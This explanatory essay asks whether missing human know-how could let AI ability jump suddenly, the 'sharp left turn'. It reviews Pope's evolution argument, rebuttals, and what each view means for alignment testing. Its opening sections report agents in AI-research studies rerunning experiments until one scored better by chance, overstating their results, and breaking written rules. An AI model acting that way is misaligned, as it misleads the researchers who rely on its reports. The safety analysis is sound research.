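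*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

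In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The original authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

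Neither study shows that the agents lacked the unwritten know-how of experienced researchers. Epoch AI also tested models that had probably seen the paper on the human method in training, and gave Fable 5 its full text. They still fell short of the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. The paper may have left out know-how that its authors relied on, as descriptions of laboratory methods often do. But one of the models abandoned the method after several disappointing experiments, which might reflect poor persistence or poor debugging. Kirgis and colleagues also say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, which could explain some of its low score.

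Several of the failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study had nothing to do with unwritten knowledge. The agents broke a written limit of nine pages, ignored written rules about how long to explore, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Reviews by AI systems had already raised many of the criticisms that the original authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Ryle would say that stating a criticism and knowing how to act on it are different abilities, so missing know-how remains a possible explanation. The researchers disagree with one another about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

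The set-up may have contributed too. A software fault reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and the agents lost some of what they had learned with each reset. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and they knew an AI had written the papers they were grading. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, which makes the software a less likely explanation. However, two papers are a very small sample.

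AI systems do better at research when they have a score to improve. Import AI (2026) reports that Locus, a system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7% on a test of improving small models, ahead of every leading general-purpose agent, and beat the human baseline when it had far more computing power. Having a score may explain more of the difference between this result and the rejected papers than tacit knowledge does. An agent that gets a score every hour can tell when an approach has failed, but the real test of a research question is whether other scientists find the answer useful years later.

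Researchers could test directly whether agents lack the necessary know-how by giving some agents recordings of the original authors discussing which ideas to drop and why, others the same amount of general advice, and the rest only the question. If the recordings helped much more than the general advice, the agents had probably lacked the authors' know-how. If not, the agents might not be using what they already know, or the authors might never have put the important part into words. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) instead gives agents a series of research tasks and measures whether experience with earlier ones changes how they explore later ones.

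## Does the missing knowledge leave room for a sudden jump in AI ability?

AI systems still lack some human know-how, and researchers disagree about how quickly these systems could acquire it. The speed matters for safety. If ability rises gradually, developers can check at each stage whether their methods for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions still work. They might not have time to do this if ability rises suddenly.

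In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicted a sudden jump in AI ability, the "sharp left turn" (quoted in Byrnes 2025, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*). Soares expects some system to generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He expects its alignment to fail at the same time. His central analogy is human evolution. Humans reached the Moon even though natural selection never favoured rocket engineers. They also invented condoms, despite having been selected for producing offspring.

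### Pope's argument

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, agrees that humans made a sudden leap but argues that its cause was peculiar to evolution. The argument has three steps:

1. Humans leapt ahead when they became able to pass on what they learned during their lives. In other species, on Pope's account, everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes carry on. Human culture keeps part of each generation's learning for the next to build on.
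2. AI training has no blocked channel of this kind. Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, and they keep what it learns. They don't train millions of small models and delete each one.
3. Since AI development lacks the cause of the human leap, the leap gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI.

A rough calculation supports the first step. Suppose that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

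2 × 3,600 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Pope puts the figure at about 1.2 billion updates. In the same 20 years, evolution makes one update, by slightly changing how common different genes are. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still makes about 120,000 updates' worth of progress. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times evolution's pace.

Nobody knows how many updates a brain makes, or whether one update is worth as much as a generation of natural selection, though Pope thinks it is probably worth more. But the conclusion holds even if these estimates are far off. If culture preserved only one part in 10 million, it would still be about 120 times as fast as evolution.

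The second step depends on how developers use computing power. They train each new model from scratch, which is wasteful in the way evolution was, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much, for example, recovering the work of all the earlier models would add only about 11% to the computing power used for the newest. Pope doubts that AI research has unused resources on anything like the billionfold scale that culture made available.

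### A one-time harvest?

People can easily turn this into the stronger claim that AI has already had its one big gain from human culture, when pretraining taught models what people had accumulated, and that there won't be a second.

Pope's essay argues that AI development has no hidden waste on evolution's scale. That could be true even if models had read only a small part of what people know, and the essay doesn't claim that they have read most of it. A commenter came closer to that claim by summarising Pope as saying that AI training is like "already having culture".

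Pope did too, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). He described learning to predict data as moving all the information in it into the model, "and then you're done". He later added that the model has to learn the patterns behind the data, since a table that stored every sentence could not answer new questions. But a model that has absorbed everything in its data can still lack knowledge that the data leaves out.

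In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expressed the idea of a single harvest by comparing training data to fossil fuel. "We have but one internet," he said, according to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*. He was talking about text, but people produce new know-how every day, and most of it never reaches the internet. The harvest was therefore incomplete, even allowing for what models can infer.

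The gaps in what models have learned from people don't refute Pope's argument, though. Culture changed the rate at which people accumulated knowledge, and every generation since has benefited. Collecting what today's bakers and surgeons know would add a fixed amount, and the gain would stop once models had learned it all. Culture also started from almost nothing. If models already have half of people's useful know-how, collecting the rest can only double what they have. If they have a tenth, it can multiply what they have by ten at most. Nobody has measured the share, but both factors are far below 100,000.

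The amount a system knows can be a poor guide to its ability, however, because one missing piece of knowledge can make the rest useless. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory task has three stages, and a system succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 1% of the time. It then completes the whole task 0.8% of the time. If it learns the difficult stage as well as the others, its success rate rises to 73%, a 90-fold improvement from one piece of know-how. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (Mowshowitz, 2023) similarly describes human progress as people gaining an ability, getting stuck for lack of another, and using what they had to get past the obstacle.

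### The case for a second harvest

The argument for a sudden jump is that the know-how missing from text corpora is an overhang, meaning a store of usable knowledge that could give a large, quick gain once somebody finds a way to use it. Factories, hospitals and laboratories could not run without this know-how, and models could now learn it from recordings, interviews and practice. Whatever one copy of a model learned could then spread to all the others.

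The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has emphasized this case. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he complains that AI developers are "throwing away the most valuable data". In a 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel suggested that copies of one model could do different jobs throughout the economy, learn each as a person would, and pool what they had learned. The model would then effectively be superintelligent, even if nobody had improved its learning algorithm. Sutskever described the starting point as "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor.

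This version of the case challenges Pope's second step, because today's AI systems do have a blocked channel. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that a model loses whatever it learns during a conversation when the conversation ends, and compares this to amnesia. The model's loss is more complete than that of the amnesic patient H.M., who kept new skills such as mirror tracing.

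Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection in 2023. He suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat window to check whether the model has retained it. This loss does resemble the loss of an animal's learning when it dies. But an animal does nearly all its learning during its life, while a model does most of its learning in training, and the developer keeps the result. Updating the weights with what a model learns in use would add to a large flow of learning that is already passed on, whereas on Pope's account no comparable flow reached the next generation before culture.

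Developers have also begun to let models learn from experience by retraining them on real work and having them keep notes. But in early 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* ranked the lack of continual learning among the biggest obstacles to general-purpose AI.

*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026) illustrates a weakness of notes with a line of saxophone students. Each student has one session with the instrument, then writes notes for the next, who has never played. Because the notes are text, they leave out the same things a saxophone manual does. Models have an advantage over these students because they can also save working code, as GPT-6.2 Astra could when it practised with a simulated humanoid robot.

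### Keeping what culture always lost

AI systems could also preserve a kind of learning that no human culture has kept. Pope assumes, for the sake of argument, that only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survives. A machine's practised skill need not be lost in this way, because a developer can save all of its weights.

This would be more than a second harvest, because the knowledge would come from the machines' own experience and could keep growing after they had learned everything people could teach them. It is the closest AI parallel to the change Pope describes in humans.

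The figure of 9,999 parts greatly exaggerates the possible gain, though. Millions of other people know much of what each person loses, and much of the rest is of no use to anyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 copies of a model each learn 100 lessons at work in a year. Ninety are the same for every copy, nine are useful only in that workplace (such as which oven runs hot), and one is useful elsewhere and learned by no other copy. Pooling gives 90 + 1,000 = 1,090 lessons worth sharing, out of 100,000 learned. That is about 12 times the 91 that one copy could take to another job.

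### What would make the gain sudden?

A large store of missing know-how could lead to either a sudden jump in AI ability or decades of steady progress, depending mostly on how AI systems acquire it.

| A sudden gain is more likely if | A gradual gain is more likely if |
|---|---|
| One method works in many fields | Each field needs its own method or data |
| Recordings are cheap, or already exist unused | People have to make each recording and agree to share it |
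| Skill in one field carries over to others | Little carries over, as Hugh-Jones expects |
| Attempts are quick, or simulators are accurate | Each attempt takes days or weeks in the physical world |
| Copies can combine what they learn | Combining copies damages their skills |
| The method arrives late and works well at once | Developers use weak early versions for years |

The last row concerns timing, since an overhang grows while nobody can use the data. If companies record work for ten years before anyone knows how to train on the recordings, the first working method will have ten years of data to draw on. If developers train on the recordings as they come in, even inefficiently, a later method will have less left to gain from them. Robotics companies already train on their recordings as they collect them.

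Another example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose AI systems lack the know-how for 100 fields. Developers can work on ten at a time, and each group takes two years.

| Invented case | Fields learned after 2 years | After 5 years | Time to learn all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing carries over between fields | 10 | 20 | 20 years |
| Each group takes 20% less time than the one before | 10 | 30 | 9 years |
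| One method opens 80 fields in three months; the rest take as long as before | 80 | 100 | 4¼ years |

In the middle case, the first 30 fields take nearly five years and the other 70 take four. Anyone tracking the time per field could see the acceleration coming. For the first two years, though, progress looks exactly the same as when nothing carries over.

The last case is the closest to a sharp left turn. Even then, developers would probably try the method in a few fields before applying it to all 80, which would give them some warning. The case also assumes that no field needs slow physical trials. If 40 of the 80 fields required experiments that take a year, AI could not gain the abilities for those 40 within three months, however good the method was.

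### New data or better judgement?

Pope still thinks progress could be fast if AI systems do AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. For instance, a system might get better at bioengineering by gathering and analysing biological data in a very fast cycle. This would resemble a second harvest of data, except that much of it would come from nature instead of people.

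He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would introduce a way of learning many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. He also expects the gains to be narrower, since it would be hard for a system to become competent in a new field without data from that field.

In a reply to Mowshowitz, Pope argues that a model can't get far in most fields by training on its own output. The model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and the model trains on the best. This works as long as the scores reflect real quality, as they do in chess, where the rules determine who won. Judging between two scientific theories or military strategies is much harder. In such fields, Pope expects the scores to drift away from real quality, after which more rounds of training stop helping.

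Byrnes thinks Pope concentrates on the wrong part of the process. In his view, progress needs three ingredients:

- people or machines have to generate ideas and pass them on;
- they have to select the good ones;
- they have to keep building on what they selected, with no fixed end point.

Pope's argument covers the first ingredient, which language models already largely have. Byrnes thinks the big change will come when AI systems also have the other two in every field. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data.

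Selection can rely on experiments or on judgement about which ideas are plausible and fit together. Byrnes calls experiments the fuel and this judgement "the engine and steering wheel", because a researcher needs judgement to decide which experiment to run and what the result means. Some scientists make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements. He therefore rejects measuring an AI system's progress by the number of datasets it has collected.

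If he is right, the amount of unwritten know-how matters less than it seems, because a system with good enough judgement could rediscover much of it. Humans discovered it with brains that have hardly changed in 100,000 years, and nobody taught them to make steel or vaccines. But they needed thousands of years and an enormous number of physical trials, so their history doesn't show that judgement alone makes the process quick. Judgement is also largely tacit, and it may be both the most valuable know-how missing from the corpora and the hardest to record.

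Byrnes wrote in 2025 that publicly available AI systems did not yet have all three ingredients to any significant degree. They have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but software can check proofs, so this is a weak test of judgement. In 2026 the original authors rejected the two AI-written research papers, which is a little evidence that AI judgement remains poor where software can't check the work.

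### Text that models have read but not understood

The commenter who summarised Pope's argument suggests a different source of overhang. Models have already been trained on much of what people have written, but they may understand it poorly. A model that passed some threshold of understanding could tell good ideas from bad and reliably build on the good ones, which would suddenly make all the text it was trained on more useful.

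The commenter imagines copying a 12-year-old's mind into a computer and giving the copies 1,000 years to read the entire internet. The copies might produce nothing of value, because they would not know what to read or how to divide the work. Copies of the same person at 19 might also fail, but they would have some chance of doing extremely well. The 19-year-old is only modestly more able, but that difference affects every later choice about what to learn.

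Ruan and colleagues' experiment with inferred reasoning gives this idea some support. It produced a large gain from existing text, but the gain came from deliberate extra training, not from crossing a threshold. Another commenter replied that if developers use each generation of models to filter or write training data for the next, as some already do, they will get this gain a little with each generation.

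A jump that came from better understanding of existing text could be faster than one that came from collecting new data, because it would need no cameras, robots or cooperation from employees. But it would have a firmer limit, because better understanding of a recipe can't recover a detail about one baker's touch that no text reflects.

### Did culture really cause the human leap?

Kulveit doubts Pope's historical account. Other animals also pass on what they learn, for example when their young imitate them, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. Kulveit asks why, if passing on more was so valuable, the ability to do so hadn't evolved earlier. He suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of culture as a second search process, running across many brains at once. That search found fire, symbolic language and trade.

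Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string magically gives a human ancestor a large advantage. Our ancestors could have been well able to pass on knowledge and still not have known the string. If the human leap was like that, a tiny discovery could be enough for AI to jump too, so the amount of know-how missing from corpora is a poor guide to whether it could. A critic replied that animals can't pass on much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Kulveit answered that language is exactly the sort of discovery he has in mind.

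Mowshowitz mainly questions what Pope infers from the history. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably worry less about sudden jumps in AI, so the actual history should make them worry somewhat more.

Pope answers in terms of probability. Let *G* be the claim that learning processes have a general tendency to make sharp left turns. Learning about the human leap multiplies the odds of *G* by:

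*P*(leap | *G*) / *P*(leap | not *G*)

Soares's argument requires the probability on the bottom of the ratio to be close to zero, which would make the leap very strong evidence. Pope puts both probabilities close to 1, arguing that evolution's waste would have led to the leap anyway. The ratio is then about 1, so the leap is almost no evidence.

Kulveit's doubts make it hard to be confident in either extreme. With invented probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio is 3, and someone who initially gave *G* a 20% chance would raise it to 43%, which is a substantial change but far from proof.

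Mowshowitz also thinks the two fast routes Pope allows are very similar to culture. He compares an AI system that seeks out training data to people preparing lessons for their children. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, with many fast copies in parallel, he expects the change to take a few years at most, which he considers sharp enough. Pope replies that fast progress is not a sharp left turn unless existing alignment methods also fail.

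### Warning time and testing

These views have different implications for how much warning people would get and whether they could test alignment methods along the way.

| View | Likely warning | Testing along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Pope | Visible growth in AI-led research or data gathering | Mostly possible, starting with current systems |
| Second harvest, field by field | Years | Possible in each new field |
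| Second harvest, one broad method | Perhaps months, plus any visible collection of data | Possible only in the first few fields |
| Byrnes | Perhaps a couple of years | Useful, but unable to give high confidence |
| Commenter on Pope's essay | Little, since the text is already there | Depends on how smoothly understanding improves |
| Mowshowitz | A few years at most | Results may not carry over to stronger systems |
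| Kulveit | Unclear, because the human case is poorly understood | Unclear for the same reason |

Pope is the most optimistic about testing. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, which make 88 possible pairs, and suggests picking a pair and checking whether the advance makes the technique work less well. He expects little interference in most pairs, except those involving methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure.

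Mowshowitz objects that such tests are circular. People who expect a sharp left turn already accept that alignment methods work reasonably well on today's systems. They predict that the methods will fail at higher levels of ability, which tests at the present level can't rule out.

A second harvest would also come through new data, which Pope considers the riskier of his two routes. He thinks a model's values depend much more on its training data than on its architecture, and that repeated rounds of training on new data could have effects that are hard to predict. Recordings of people at work show them taking shortcuts and hiding things as well as using their skills, so a model could learn those habits too.

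Continual learning makes testing even harder. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that continual learning would have serious implications for alignment research that assumes fixed weights. Byrnes argues that no test before release can give high confidence in a system that will later discover new ideas and options. He is more hopeful about supervising systems while they work, but doubts that people can keep up.

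Gradual release would help. Patel told Sutskever that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever said that any plan of his would include releasing a system in stages. If a model learns at work, developers would have to treat each substantial update as a new release and test it before copying what one instance has learned to the others.
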